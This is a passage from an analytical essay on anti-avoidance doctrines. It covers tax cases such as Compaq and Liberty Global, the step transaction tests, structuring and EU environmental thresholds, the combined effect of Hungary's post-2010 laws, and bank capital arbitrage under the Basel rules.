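In *Compaq Computer Corp. v. Commissioner* (1999), the U.S. Tax Court used the second figure, rejected the tax benefits and upheld a negligence penalty. In *Compaq Computer Corporation and Subsidiaries versus Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2001), Judge Jones, writing for an appeals court, reversed that decision. She objected that the Tax Court had counted taxes when they reduced the profit but ignored the credit that restored it. Another appeals court had already approved identical trades by a different company.

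Jones was right that the Tax Court's calculation was lopsided, but none of the three figures measures the harm to the public. The U.S. Treasury gave up $3.4 million in credits and collected $0.6 million, so it lost about $2.7 million on an hour of trading. A judge applying an effects test would have started with that loss, and would then have had to decide whether Congress meant to give the credit to people who own shares so briefly.

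Congress answered that question in 1997 by generally requiring shareholders to hold a stock for at least 16 days around the dividend date to get the credit. Days on which they have hedged away the risk do not count. Large claims continued. Law360's *Tax Court Nixes Trader's $170M Dividend Tax Break* reports that a trading firm claimed over $25 million in foreign tax credits and $170 million in dividend deductions for 2012, and lost because its transactions failed an anti-abuse rule.

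### What each test requires

American courts developed two tests from *Gregory*. Under the business purpose test, the taxpayer needs some reason for the transaction besides saving tax. Under the economic substance test, the transaction has to change the taxpayer's financial position or offer a realistic chance of profit. The courts disagreed about how to combine them. Some accepted a transaction if it passed either test. The appeals court in Colgate's case weighed the two together as related factors.

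In 2010 Congress settled this in section 7701(o) of the tax code. Where the economic substance doctrine is relevant, a transaction must now pass both tests. It must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from federal income tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose apart from that tax. Anyone who relies on a chance of profit must show that the expected pre-tax profit, after fees, is substantial compared with the expected tax benefit. Congress also told the Treasury to write regulations that would treat foreign taxes as an expense in appropriate cases, which would leave a trade like Compaq's with no pre-tax profit. Congress did not define "substantial", so planners have no exact figure to aim for. The taxpayer generally has the burden of proving the tax authority wrong.

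The UK added a general anti-abuse rule in 2013 to supplement *Ramsay*. It applies to abusive arrangements that have a tax advantage as one of their main purposes. An arrangement is abusive if entering into it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action", which lawyers call the double reasonableness test. A judge who thinks a scheme is unreasonable must still let it stand if others could reasonably disagree. Signs of abuse include contrived steps and an intention to exploit shortcomings in the law. The tax authority, HMRC, must prove that the arrangement is abusive and that its own correction is just and reasonable. An advisory panel gives an opinion first.

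Canada has had a general anti-avoidance rule since 1988 and strengthened it in 2024. The rule used to exempt transactions undertaken primarily for genuine non-tax reasons. It now covers any transaction with a tax benefit as one of its main purposes. A significant lack of economic substance now tends to indicate abuse but does not prove it. Signs that a transaction lacks substance include money moving in a circle and an expected tax benefit larger than the expected non-tax return. The taxpayer has to disprove the tax benefit and the tax purpose, while the government has to show what the tax provisions were for and how the transaction frustrated them.

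Canada's Supreme Court had already used the older version against a scheme much like the near-subsidiaries. A company generally can no longer deduct its old business losses after someone acquires control of it, which for this purpose means a majority of the votes. In *Deans Knight* (2023), an investor used a contract to get nearly all the benefits of control without buying that majority, and the Court denied the deductions.

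The penalties differ too. The last column of the table shows how good the odds would have to be before a scheme with Colgate's figures was worth trying. If T is the tax saved, c the cost of the scheme and s the penalty rate, the taxpayer breaks even when the chance of keeping the savings is

(c + sT) / (T + sT).

With T at $33.3 million, c at $6 million and no penalty, the answer is 18%.

| | What the arrangement must lack or do to fail | Who must prove it | Penalty, as a share of the tax | Break-even chance |
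|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Lack a real economic change or a substantial non-tax purpose | Taxpayer must generally disprove both | 20%, or 40% if undisclosed | 32% or 41% |
| United Kingdom | Seek a tax advantage by means nobody could reasonably think reasonable | HMRC | 60% | 49% |
| Canada | Seek a tax benefit and misuse the law | Taxpayer on benefit and purpose, government on abuse | 25%, avoidable by disclosure | 34% |

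A taxpayer also keeps the savings if nobody ever examines the return, so even 49% may be easy to reach where audits are rare.

### Whether the doctrines reduce avoidance

Good evidence on whether the general rule reduces avoidance is scarce, partly because a scheme that someone decides not to try leaves no record. HMRC's estimates of the tax lost to avoidance have fallen a good deal since the mid-2000s. But over the same period the UK made promoters disclose their schemes, made users pay disputed tax up front and cut its corporate tax rate, so the general rule may explain little of the fall.

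Officials have used these powers sparingly. After *Ramsay*, British tax inspectors needed clearance from head office before they could invoke it. In 1991, the panel that polices British company accounts gained the power to override technical compliance when accounts did not give a true and fair view. McBarnet found that, as of 2001, the panel had never used that power against creative compliance. Until 2022, American tax examiners needed a senior executive's approval to raise the economic substance doctrine.

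Rare use could mean that the threat had worked, just as the low rate of federal objections to voting changes before *Shelby County* could mean that states had reformed. McBarnet thinks regulators' caution is the better explanation for British accounting, because companies were still publishing accounts that others in the field considered aggressive. Regulators worried that losing in court would encourage imitators, or that winning could produce a judgment that gave advisers new material.

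Recent American cases about microcaptives suggest that the 2010 penalty did not deter everyone. Microcaptives are small insurance companies that business owners set up to insure their own firms. The firm deducts the premiums, and the insurer can choose to pay tax only on its investment income. Sunil Patel, an eye doctor in West Texas, began using such insurance in 2011, according to The Tax Adviser's *Penalties under codified economic substance doctrine upheld*. The Tax Court ruled against him on 12 November 2025, in its first decision on when the codified doctrine applies.

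Bloomberg Law's *Microcaptive Case Warrants Harsher Tax Penalties, Court Says* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the same court imposed the 40% penalty on Curtis Kadau, an owner of a metal-coating business. Federal Tax Procedure's *More on the Economic Substance Doctrine (ESD) and Relevancy in § 7701(o)* (2026) calls the arrangement smoke and mirrors and the result unsurprising. Two cases of people who went ahead show little about how many others the penalty deterred. But if the first ruling took 15 years, the penalty probably seemed remote to most people considering a scheme.

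### Certainty

Critics of these doctrines say that people should be able to work out what they owe before they act. A broad principle gives officials more discretion, and a judge may not decide what it means until years after the transaction. Compaq's treasurer could not have known that one court would call his trade negligent and another would approve it. The separate penalty for transactions that fail the economic substance doctrine makes this uncertainty worse, because relying honestly on a lawyer's advice is no defence.

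Judges may also respond to the public mood. Likhovski (2008), in *The Duke and the Lady*, argues that politics strongly influenced Judge Learned Hand when he decided Gregory's case in the appeals court. In the weeks before the decision, newspapers had reported heavily on tax avoidance by rich men, especially the former Treasury Secretary Andrew Mellon.

The usual reply is that the uncertainty falls mostly on people who look for the boundary between tax planning and abuse. A family that buys a house or a firm that builds a factory seldom needs to know exactly where that boundary is. Someone buying a ready-made loss does need to know, and will use a precise answer to stop just short of the boundary. McBarnet adds that governments turned to broad principles because people had exploited the specific rules. She also thinks that doubt about how a regulator will use a broad power can make companies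 more careful, at least until they notice that the regulator never uses it.

Guidance on how to apply a broad principle brings back the problem of specific rules that can be gamed. British accounting regulators spent nine years and four drafts on a principle that companies should report the substance of their transactions. Companies demanded examples of how it would apply, and some then treated the examples as rules to plan around. A 1999 Australian government review called for clarity about the country's anti-avoidance rule without "mapping the minefield", but McBarnet points out that this restates the problem without solving it.

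The Tax Court tried to protect ordinary planning in Patel's case by holding that a judge must first decide whether the doctrine is relevant, a question separate from the two-part test (Tax Controversy 360, *Tax Court confirms codified economic substance doctrine requires threshold relevancy determination*, 2025). A company may borrow money instead of issuing shares largely for tax reasons, but Congress plainly offered that choice. In its bulletin *Tax Court Decision in Patel Clarifies Scope of the Economic Substance Doctrine*, the law firm Miller & Chevalier notes that the court expressly disagreed with a trial court's ruling in *Liberty Global*, and expects the Patel decision to reduce the risk for routine transactions.

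The reply is strong for a case like Colgate's, where a $600 return was clearly not the reason for a $205 million partnership. It is weaker for Compaq, which bought real shares at market prices under rules that did not yet set a minimum holding period. Under the British test, the taxpayer gets the benefit of the doubt in such cases and keeps the tax savings if reasonable people disagree about the scheme, unless *Ramsay* or a specific rule defeats it.

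## The Liberty Global transaction and sequences of permitted steps

A limit that applies to one proposal at a time can miss the harm that several proposals do together. Suppose a city forbids any policy that would reduce the number of bus trips by more than 1%. Ten policies in a row that each take 0.9% all comply, and the share of trips left is

0.991¹⁰ ≈ 0.914,

so residents have lost about 8.6% of their trips. After 77 such policies they have lost half.

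Steps that are harmless individually can also do harm together. Suppose 1,000 people without cars can vote only by post or by taking a bus to the polling station. They can still vote if the state ends postal voting or the county cancels the bus, but not if both happen. A reviewer who compares each change with today's arrangements will approve both if they arrive in the same week. Critics of Hungary's constitutional changes after 2010 have made a similar complaint, and American courts recently considered a tax plan that worked this way.

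### A gap in the 2017 tax law

Liberty Global, Inc. is an American telecommunications company with a British parent, Liberty Global plc. In 2018 the American company owned 56.6% of Telenet Group Holding, a Belgian cable and broadband business, through a British subsidiary. The group wanted to move that stake to the British parent. TaxProf Blog's *Liberty Global and the Economic Substance Problem* (2026) describes this as a problem many tax practitioners have faced, because transferring a foreign subsidiary out of a U.S. company's ownership usually means paying tax. A plain sale to the parent would have produced a taxable gain of $2.4 billion.

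In 2017, Congress rewrote the tax rules on foreign profits. One provision, known as GILTI (global intangible low-taxed income), required American owners to pay tax each year on most of a foreign subsidiary's earnings. Another let American companies deduct dividends from foreign companies. In *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States of America* (2026), the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, quoted the trial judge's finding that Congress meant this deduction only for earnings exempt from GILTI.

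The wording did not quite achieve that. An American owner owed GILTI only if it still held the subsidiary on the last day of the subsidiary's tax year. If the group sold Telenet to the British parent a few days before then, no American owner would owe the tax. But the law treated the gain on such a sale as a dividend, up to the amount of the subsidiary's earnings, so Telenet's earnings for the year would still count towards the deduction. If Telenet had enough untaxed earnings, the company could deduct the whole gain.

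The accounting firm Deloitte brought the idea to Liberty Global in June 2018. The final plan, code-named Project Soy, was the sixteenth version. The companies carried it out over four days that December.

| Step | What it did on its own | Its part in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Telenet's operating company cut the recorded value of its shares by $4.6 billion | Gave its Belgian parent a claim for money, which U.S. tax law ignored because it treated the two as one company | Set an amount that the operating company would later owe |
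| The Belgian parent bought a financing company from the operating company for $4 | Moved some loans around inside what was still one taxpayer | Made the operating company a debtor of its parent |
| The operating company replaced some shares with debt and preferred stock, and became a separate corporation | Made the debts real for U.S. tax purposes and produced a gain on paper | Completed about $4.8 billion of new earnings |
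| The British subsidiary sold its Telenet stake to the British parent for a $3.2 billion note | Produced a real gain of $2.4 billion | Used the new earnings to turn the gain into a deductible dividend |

Telenet ran the same business after the third step as before the first. The earnings available to the company exceeded its gain by about $99 million.

Liberty Global sued for a refund of about $110 million. According to Holland & Hart's *Economic Substance Doctrine Nullifies Transaction* (2023), the parties had agreed that the result would also decide a government suit for another $236 million in tax and $47 million in penalties.

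### How the courts chose what to examine

The Treasury tried to close the gap with a retroactive regulation in June 2019. Liberty Global had known this might happen, and its first tax return followed the regulation. Two months later it filed an amended return that claimed the full deduction. In 2022 the trial court invalidated the regulation because the Treasury had issued it without inviting public comment, so the government relied instead on the economic substance doctrine.

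Liberty Global admitted that none of the three preparatory steps had meaningfully changed its economic position or served a substantial non-tax purpose, but it argued that the economic substance doctrine did not apply. A congressional report had listed organizing a corporation among the basic business choices that judges should normally respect, and Liberty Global asked the court to consider only the operating company's conversion into a corporation.

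In *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States of America* (2023), Judge Jackson of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado disregarded the three preparatory steps, which left a sale with a taxable gain of $2.4 billion. He reasoned that the new earnings and the gap in the law were each worthless without the other. The company had also admitted that it probably would not have taken the steps without expecting the sale. He distinguished an earlier case, *Sala*, in which a taxpayer's investment programme had two phases with a clear break between them, and only the first had produced the claimed tax loss.

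The appeals court affirmed his decision by two votes to one on 21 April 2026. Judge Murphy pointed out that Congress had defined "transaction" to include a series of transactions. He wrote that if a few ordinary steps could protect a whole plan, advisers would quickly learn to add some to every plan.

Judge Eid dissented, arguing that the doctrine should apply only where the words of a tax provision depend on economic reality, as "loss" and "indebtedness" do. Taking the steps one by one, she reasoned that the choice of a company's legal form does not depend on economic reality, and that the Supreme Court had let taxpayers choose when to sell property even if tax was their only reason. She added that the government would have taxed the same earnings if the sale had taken place on 31 December, so it could not call them artificial just because the sale took place on the 28th.

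That is a fair criticism of the word "artificial". But the company would hardly have created billions of dollars in earnings if it had expected to pay tax on them. Each step is reasonably defensible when a judge considers it alone, but the steps eliminate the tax only in combination.

On 17 August 2026, the full Tenth Circuit declined to rehear *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States* (2026), with three of its twelve judges dissenting. Eid cited *Patel*, the microcaptive case in which the Tax Court treated relevance as a separate question. Taxpayers therefore face different approaches in different courts.

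### The step transaction doctrine

The government's second argument, which neither court ruled on, relied on the step transaction doctrine. Under this doctrine, a judge can treat formally separate steps as one transaction and base the tax on the overall result. American courts use three tests to decide when to do this.

Under the binding commitment test, which is the narrowest, a judge combines the steps only if the parties were already bound to take the later ones when they took the first. In *Commissioner v. Gordon* (1968), the Supreme Court refused to combine two distributions of shares made about two years apart, because the company had not committed itself to the later one.

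Under the mutual interdependence test, a judge asks whether some steps would have been pointless without the rest. Under the end result test, the judge asks whether the parties planned all the steps together from the start to reach a particular outcome.

Project Soy would probably pass the binding commitment test and keep its tax benefits. Companies with the same parent seldom need a contract to be sure that the next step will happen, and without a contract, a judge applying the test has no reason to combine the steps. The plan would almost certainly fail the mutual interdependence test, given what the company admitted about the preparatory steps. The sale would have moved Telenet to the British parent without those steps, but they depended on the sale, and they are the steps the government wanted to disregard. The plan would also fail the end result test, since Liberty Global itself called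 Project Soy a "unitary plan" to get the tax treatment it expected.

Small changes to the facts would make the tests' results differ more. In the table, "combined" means the judge treats the steps as one, so the taxpayer probably loses.

| Facts | Binding commitment | Mutual interdependence | End result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Soy, with no contract to sell | Separate | Combined | Combined |
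| The same steps, with a contract to sell signed first | Combined | Combined | Combined |
| The sale was planned from the start, but the preparatory steps were worth taking anyway | Separate | Separate | Combined |
| The preparatory steps were useful only with a sale, but nobody had decided to sell | Separate | Combined | Probably separate |

A planner can avoid the binding commitment test by leaving a contract unsigned. Avoiding the mutual interdependence test is harder because each step needs a believable business reason. To avoid the end result test, the planner must have no plan, or at least leave no record of one. This makes the broader tests harder to game, but courts applying them also rely more heavily on emails, memos and admissions. Liberty Global left unusually good evidence, and a company that has read the opinions will probably put less in writing.

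### Split deposits and split projects

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. A customer with $95,000 could avoid a report by making ten deposits of $9,500 on different days or at different banks, so Congress made it a crime to break up transactions to avoid the report. This is called structuring, and it is illegal even if the money was legally obtained and each deposit is legal by itself.

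In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), a gambler brought $100,000 in cash to a Nevada casino to pay part of a debt. When he learned that the casino would have to report the payment, he went to several local banks and bought cashier's checks for less than $10,000 at each to avoid a report. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because prosecutors had not proved he knew that splitting up transactions in this way was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year, but prosecutors still have to prove that the customer was trying to avoid the report.

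In European environmental law, by contrast, a 1985 directive requires governments to assess projects likely to have significant effects on the environment, and lets them set thresholds for some kinds of project. Ireland exempted peat extraction on less than 50 hectares from assessment. In *Commission v. Ireland* (C-392/96, 1999), the European Court of Justice held that Ireland could not set thresholds by size alone, without considering a project's location and its cumulative effect with other projects. No peat project in Ireland had ever undergone an assessment, although small-scale extraction had become mechanized and was steadily destroying valuable bogs.

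The court said that developers must not defeat the directive by splitting projects, but its reasoning did not depend on anyone having tried to. Ten unconnected peat diggers can destroy a bog as thoroughly as one company that divides its site into ten. A purpose test like the one for structuring would not cover the unconnected diggers.

### Look-back periods, proposers and baselines

Anyone who writes an aggregation rule, which judges several steps together, has to decide how far back to look. If the city limits the total loss of bus trips to 1% in any three years, it can still cut 0.9% every three years, though ten such cuts would take 27 years from first to last. With no time limit, a cut from decades ago could use up the whole allowance and prevent any further cuts by a council that had nothing to do with it.

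The drafter must also decide whose steps to combine. Judge Jackson considered Liberty Global's intentions even where another company in the group had carried out the step, because Liberty Global had coordinated the steps. That approach works for a corporate group but not for the case of the voters who lost both postal ballots and the bus, since the state and the county may never have spoken to each other. In a futarchy where anyone can propose a policy for a fee, people could also easily evade a rule that combined only policies from the same proposer, by submitting them under several names.

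The outcome also depends on the baseline. If reviewers compare each bus cut with the service just before it, all ten pass. If they instead compare the service after each cut with the service in a fixed year, the second cut fails because it brings the total loss to 1.8%. But with a fixed baseline, a city that had expanded its bus service by 20% could later remove nearly all of that expansion without breaking the limit. The baseline in *Beer*, the New Orleans redistricting case, moved with every change, but small losses could not add up because the Supreme Court permitted none.

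Judges sometimes need to separate the steps of a plan instead of combining them. A taxpayer can put a sham inside a profitable business deal and point to the total profit. The congressional report on the economic substance doctrine therefore said that courts may "aggregate, disaggregate, or otherwise recharacterize" a transaction. A legislature could likewise hide a harmful clause in a generous bill, and a reviewer who looked only at the bill's total effect would miss it.

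### Catching unrelated measures

Business groups thought the Liberty Global ruling gave the government too much freedom. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief for the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* repeats Eid's complaint that the ruling gives the government a "blank check". Crowell & Moring's *Amici Rally Behind Liberty Global* reports similar arguments from other groups, which fear challenges to routine transactions that comply with the tax code. Alston & Bird's *Liberty Global* (2026) warns of risk for any planning that relies on applying detailed provisions literally.

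The case is weak support for the claim that judges will join unrelated steps, because the company admitted that its steps were connected. The worry about later cases is more reasonable, because the appeals court declined to decide whether basic business transactions are exempt when they stand alone or form part of some other bundle. A company with a less contrived plan therefore cannot tell in advance how a judge will group its steps.

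Rules that combine steps by their effects have a harder problem, which is that they favor whoever proposes first. If ten city departments each want to cut bus trips by 0.9% for unrelated reasons, a 1% limit on the total lets the first department proceed and stops the other nine, even if one of them has a much better reason. Similarly, if the county cancels its bus after the state ends postal voting, the county gets all the blame for a harm that both governments caused. Reviewers could consider all pending proposals together and choose among them, or let the later proposer go ahead if it repairs the damage, for instance by paying for taxis on election day, but either option takes more work than checking a list.

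A purpose requirement doesn't fully solve this either. A shopkeeper whose insurance covers only $10,000 in cash has a good reason to make frequent deposits just below that amount, but those deposits look like structuring. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reported in 2017 that tax investigators had enforced the structuring law mainly against people whose money came from legal sources. Congress restricted seizures under that law in 2019.

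How broadly a rule should combine steps depends partly on what happens to people it catches by mistake. Structuring can bring up to five years in prison, so prosecutors should have to prove a purpose. A peat digger whose small site is counted with its neighbours' needs an environmental assessment, but may still get permission to dig.

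## Hungary after 2010: ordinary laws with a combined effect

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 53% of the party-list vote in Hungary's 2010 election and 68% of the seats in parliament, more than the two thirds needed to change anything in the constitution. In less than three years, Fidesz passed a new constitution and more than 400 other laws. Kim Lane Scheppele, a Princeton scholar of constitutional law, argued that these laws together left the opposition almost no chance of taking power, although nearly every one resembled a law in some respectable democracy.

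Scheppele (2013), in *Not Your Father's Authoritarianism*, called the result a "Frankenstate", after the monster Frankenstein made from parts of other bodies. The constraint list was informal. Outside reviewers expected a democracy to have features such as contested elections, a constitutional court and independent agencies, and Hungary had them all. Scheppele says that while in opposition, Fidesz prepared its plan by paying many law firms to draft small pieces of it, so the lawyers may not have known what they were helping to build.

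In a later article, *Worst Practices and the Transnational Legal Order*, Scheppele explains why borrowing laws from other countries protects a government so well from criticism. The government looks for the worst practices in established democracies and copies them. Critics then have to explain why Germany may keep a rule that Hungary may not.

### Five measures and their foreign relatives

Parliament halved its own size, so it had to redraw every electoral district. According to Scheppele, the new districts varied in size by up to 25%, as Germany allowed. The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, recommends no more than 10%. A vote in a district 25% below the average size counts for 1.25 / 0.75 ≈ 1.67 times as much as a vote in a district 25% above it. Unequal districts did little harm in Germany, because half the seats came from party lists and the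 seat calculation restored proportionality. Hungary filled 106 of its 199 seats from districts and had no such correction. Its small districts were mostly in the countryside, where Fidesz was strongest.

The second change to the election law was "winner compensation", which Scheppele traces to Italy. Hungary already added the votes of losing district candidates to their parties' national lists as compensation. The change also added the votes that the winner had not needed to the list of the winner's party. If the winner gets 20,000 votes and the runner-up 15,000, the runner-up's party adds 15,000 to its list, and the winner's party gets the seat and adds 4,999 to its list.

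| Election | Fidesz's share of list votes | Its share of seats |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 (old rules) | 53% | 68% |
| 2014 | 45% | 67% |
| 2018 | 49% | 67% |
| 2022 | 54% | 68% |

The old election rules already favored the largest party. Under the new ones, Fidesz twice won two thirds of the seats with less than half the vote, though a divided opposition helped.

The Constitutional Court had been the main check on Hungary's single-chamber parliament. Fidesz changed the nomination rules so that it could appoint judges with its own votes alone, then enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15, a size comparable to Italy's constitutional court, with 15, and Germany's, with 16. Fidesz also abolished a petition that had let anyone challenge a law in the abstract. No other country in Europe had such a petition, so the Venice Commission could regret its loss but not call it a European standard.

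Since 1869, Hungarian judges had been able to serve until 70. Fidesz lowered the limit to 62, the same as in Slovakia, from January 2012. This forced out about 274 judges, including four of the five appeals court presidents and 20 of the 74 Supreme Court judges, according to *The Early Retirement Age of the Hungarian Judges* (Halmai, 2017). Parliament had frozen judicial appointments until January 2012, when a new National Judicial Office took over. Its head, chosen by Fidesz, could fill the vacancies and, for a time, move any case to another court.

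A new Media Council could fine broadcasters and publishers. Britain and France also have regulators that can fine broadcasters, but Fidesz chose all five members of Hungary's council for nine-year terms.

Finally, Fidesz put much of the new system into "cardinal laws", which parliament could change only by a two-thirds vote. Spain and France give some "organic" laws extra protection too, though Spain requires only an absolute majority in its lower house.

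These measures reinforced one another. The election law helped Fidesz win two thirds of the seats, which let it fill the court, the judicial office and the Media Council. The appointees' terms were longer than parliament's four years, and the cardinal laws kept any later government with an ordinary majority from replacing the appointees or changing the election law.

Scheppele's clearest example of a combined effect is the budget process, which she describes in *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?* (2026). Parliament needed the consent of a three-member Fiscal Council to pass a budget, and if it had no budget by 31 March, the president could dissolve it and call an election. Each provision is sensible on its own, but together they meant that two council members and a president, all appointed under Fidesz, could bring down an elected government every spring.

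### The judges' case

In January 2012, the European Commission, which enforces EU law, began proceedings over the judges' retirement age. It relied on a directive against discrimination at work and argued that Hungary was treating older judges unfairly.

Hungary replied that it wanted a uniform retirement age for public employees and more openings for young lawyers. In case C-286/12, the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted both aims as legitimate but found that the law served neither properly (summarized by the Court in *The radical lowering of the retirement age for Hungarian judges*, 2012). Hungary was lowering the judges' retirement age by eight years at once while raising the general pension age from 62 to 65 over eight years. Eight age groups would leave in 2012 but only one in 2013, so openings for young lawyers would soon become scarce.

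The reasoning is careful, but it covers only harm to older workers. By that measure, the president of an appeals court suffered the same wrong as the court's most junior judge.

Hungary's own Constitutional Court had already annulled the rule in July 2012 to protect judicial independence. The court's *Decision 33/2012. (VII. 17.) AB* (2012) records seven dissents. By then many of the judges affected by the rule had lost their posts, and the ruling could not automatically reinstate them. The day after the ruling, Orbán told reporters that the system would stay.

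In March 2013 parliament replaced the rule with a gradual reduction in the judges' retirement age to 65 by 2023. The judges could return to the bench with back pay, take a stand-by post, or accept a year's salary, but they could not return to a senior position that someone else had filled. The government had assured the Court of Justice that recruiting new judges would not affect reinstatement. According to the applicants in a later case, whose statement appears on the legal database Lexploria, only two senior posts were still vacant nationwide.

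In that case, *J.B. and Others v. Hungary* (2018), 81 of the applicants to the European Court of Human Rights had taken one of the three options. Of these, 28 had asked for reinstatement, 52 had taken the money and one had taken a stand-by post. The court struck some complaints from its list and rejected the rest. In 2016 it had ruled for András Baka, the Supreme Court president whose term Fidesz had cut short by three and a half years, but it had no power to reinstate him.

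The Commission closed its case on 20 November 2013, satisfied that Hungary had complied (European Commission, 2013). Hungary had ended the form of age discrimination that the directive prohibited, but the new court presidents kept their posts.

Reviewers noticed some of the faults in the new constitution, but each complaint led at most to one repair. Halmai reports that the Venice Commission called the powers of the National Judicial Office's head excessive, and that in July 2013 the European Parliament adopted a highly critical report by 370 votes to 248. Two months later Fidesz gave up the power to move cases between courts. Scheppele therefore somewhat overstates the case when she says that almost nobody criticized the constitution's substance, as opposed to the rush in which Fidesz passed it.

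### Judging the laws together

Two days after the Commission closed the judges' case, Scheppele proposed a different kind of lawsuit in *EU Commission v. Hungary* (2013), on Verfassungsblog. The Commission would bring several related infringements to the Court of Justice at once and add the claim that together they breached Article 2 of the EU treaty, which lists democracy and the rule of law among the Union's values. If the court agreed, a government could no longer comply by making a small correction to each law, and the EU could withhold part of that government's funding until it fixed the larger problem.

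This works like the rules in tax and environmental law that count several steps as one. But it fits a little awkwardly with the rest of Scheppele's argument, because every item in the bundle has to break EU law by itself. The retirement age did, and so did Hungary's early removal of its data protection supervisor, which the Commission challenged separately and won in April 2014. District sizes and the budget deadline probably didn't break EU law, and they affected who could govern at least as much.

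The idea had some basis in EU law. Prete (2023), in *The Systemic Criterion in the Use of Infringement Proceedings*, identifies two or possibly three lines of cases about systemic breaches. But for years the Commission kept suing Hungary over one law at a time.

Article 7 of the treaty, which was meant for a country whose whole system had gone wrong, lets the other governments suspend a member's voting rights for a serious and persistent breach of the Article 2 values. The European Parliament started the procedure against Hungary in September 2018, by 448 votes to 197. All the other governments must first agree that the breach exists, so Poland's nationalist government, which faced the same procedure, could protect Hungary with a veto. The governments held hearings but never voted on a breach.

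Withholding money worked better than lawsuits. A 2020 regulation lets a qualified majority of EU governments withhold EU funds when breaches of the rule of law threaten the EU's budget directly enough. In December 2022 they suspended about €6.3 billion for Hungary, and the Commission blocked further sums under other funding rules. The conditions for release covered courts, public contracts and anti-corruption bodies together, so they addressed the laws' combined effect more fully than any of the lawsuits had. But officials could still bargain over the conditions. In December 2023 the Commission released about €10.2 billion after Hungary changed its judicial laws, a day before a summit at which EU leaders needed Orbán not to block membership talks with Ukraine. The Commission denied that the release was connected to the summit.

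### The government's defence, and scholars' doubts

Orbán's government said that it had won a free election and was using powers the constitution gave it. It said the judicial changes would make the courts more modern and efficient, and it answered most criticisms of the new constitution with a foreign example. This defence is partly sound, because several EU members do have single-chamber parliaments, and a reviewer who condemns a combination of lawful parts needs some way to tell a bad combination from an unfamiliar one. Otherwise the verdict will depend on whether the reviewer likes the government.

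Scholars who agreed that Hungary had become less democratic disagreed about how much of the change the laws explained. *From the Rule of Law to the Law of Rule* (2024) describes a "mafia state" in which political interests took precedence over law and the government ruled by decree. Drinoczi (2019) prefers the term "illiberal constitutionalism" to Scheppele's "autocratic legalism".

The first account explains some things that a study of statutes would miss. Scheppele herself reports that Orbán's loyalists took over 80% of media outlets and that the chief prosecutor never charged anyone in Orbán's circle. No foreign law served as a model for that. But the prosecutor could ignore corruption for so long because parliament had given him a long term by a two-thirds vote, so the two accounts overlap a good deal.

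In 2026 Scheppele suggested judging a democracy by whether it can hold another free and fair election in which power can change hands, according to the Kellogg Institute's *Democracy Paradox Podcast*. This test looks at the effects of laws and doesn't require comparing them. Power did change hands in Hungary in April 2026.

### The election of April 2026

Péter Magyar, a former Fidesz insider, had spent two years campaigning in villages that earlier opposition leaders seldom visited. His party, Tisza, won 55.3% of the vote and 141 of the 199 seats, according to *Breaking the Spell* (2026), a briefing by the advocacy group D-Hub. That is 71% of the seats, a larger share than Fidesz ever had. In *How Viktor Orbán Loses* (2026), Scheppele explains that the election law gave its bonus to whoever won the countryside. The law did not name Fidesz, so the bonus went to Magyar's party once he was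 ahead there.

Her earlier claim that challengers faced "hopeless odds" was therefore too strong, though the odds were still bad. Winning took 16 years, 79% turnout and a challenger who knew the system from inside. No one can say how many votes the opposition would have needed under fairer rules in 2014.

The rest of the system was built to hold back a successor with an ordinary majority. Poland suggests how that might have gone. A coalition defeated the nationalist government there in 2023 but won too few seats to change the constitution. Three years later, a hostile president and a packed constitutional court were still blocking most of its reforms. With 55% of the seats, Magyar would have faced the same obstacles and the budget deadline.

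With 71% of the seats, Magyar could amend the constitution. Even so, Scheppele wrote in the July issue of the *Journal of Democracy* that the president and the Constitutional Court would almost surely stall the most important laws. Heitzer (2026) reports in *Ungarn* that by mid-August Magyar had driven Orbán's appointees, including the president, from office. According to D-Hub, Tisza had also begun to reshape the Constitutional Court, the judiciary, the media and the cardinal laws. Fidesz had built a system that a two-thirds majority could change, and had little protection against another party winning that majority.

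Magyar now has the same power to change the constitution that Orbán had. ECPS's *Explaining Hungary's Paradox* warns that he could repeat Orbán's methods in pro-European language. Tisza has promised a new constitution, with public participation and a referendum. One of its first proposals was to limit any prime minister to a lifetime total of eight years in office. Term limits are a common democratic safeguard, but this one would also bar Orbán, the leader of the main opposition party, from returning to power.

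## Bank capital rules and off-balance-sheet conduits

A bank can raise its return on equity (its profit divided by its owners' stake) by borrowing more and using less of the owners' money. It then has less to absorb losses, and if it fails, other banks, borrowers and taxpayers may share the cost. Regulators therefore set a minimum for the owners' stake, which they call capital.

Banks have often got round that minimum by regulatory arbitrage. In an abstract reproduced in TaxProf Blog's *Fleischer* (2010), the law professor Victor Fleischer says this happens when parties restructure a deal to exploit a gap between its economics and its regulatory treatment. The risk stays about the same, but its legal treatment becomes lighter. The practice closely resembles the creative compliance that McBarnet found among tax advisers.

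### The 8% rule

In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from rich countries, agreed on a common minimum for bank capital in *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards*. A bank multiplied each asset by one of five fixed weights, added up the results, and had to have capital of at least 8% of the total. Loans to the governments of rich countries could have a weight of 0%, while home mortgages had a weight of 50% and loans to companies 100%.

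The risk weights were so crude that a loan to a company with a top credit rating required as much capital as a loan to a shaky one, as the finance magazine CFO pointed out. Safe loans pay less interest, so banks earned the least on their capital from their safest corporate borrowers and had reason to move those loans off their balance sheets. A Basel Committee working group (Jackson, Furfine and colleagues) later examined whether banks had weakened the rule in this way or by choosing riskier assets within the same weight.

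To cover promises that do not appear on a balance sheet, such as guarantees, the committee also treated a percentage of each promise as a loan. A general guarantee of someone's debt counted at 100%, and a commitment to lend for more than a year counted at 50%. A commitment of up to a year counted at 0%, because the committee thought it carried little risk. A bank could therefore avoid the 50% rate by writing a 364-day commitment and renewing it every year.

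### A $100 million portfolio on and off the balance sheet

A conduit is a company that a bank sets up to buy loans or securities. It pays for them by selling asset-backed commercial paper, debt that usually lasts 30 days or less, mainly to money market funds. The assets typically last three to five years, so the conduit has to keep selling new paper to repay the old. Investors accept this because the bank promises to pay them if the conduit can't.

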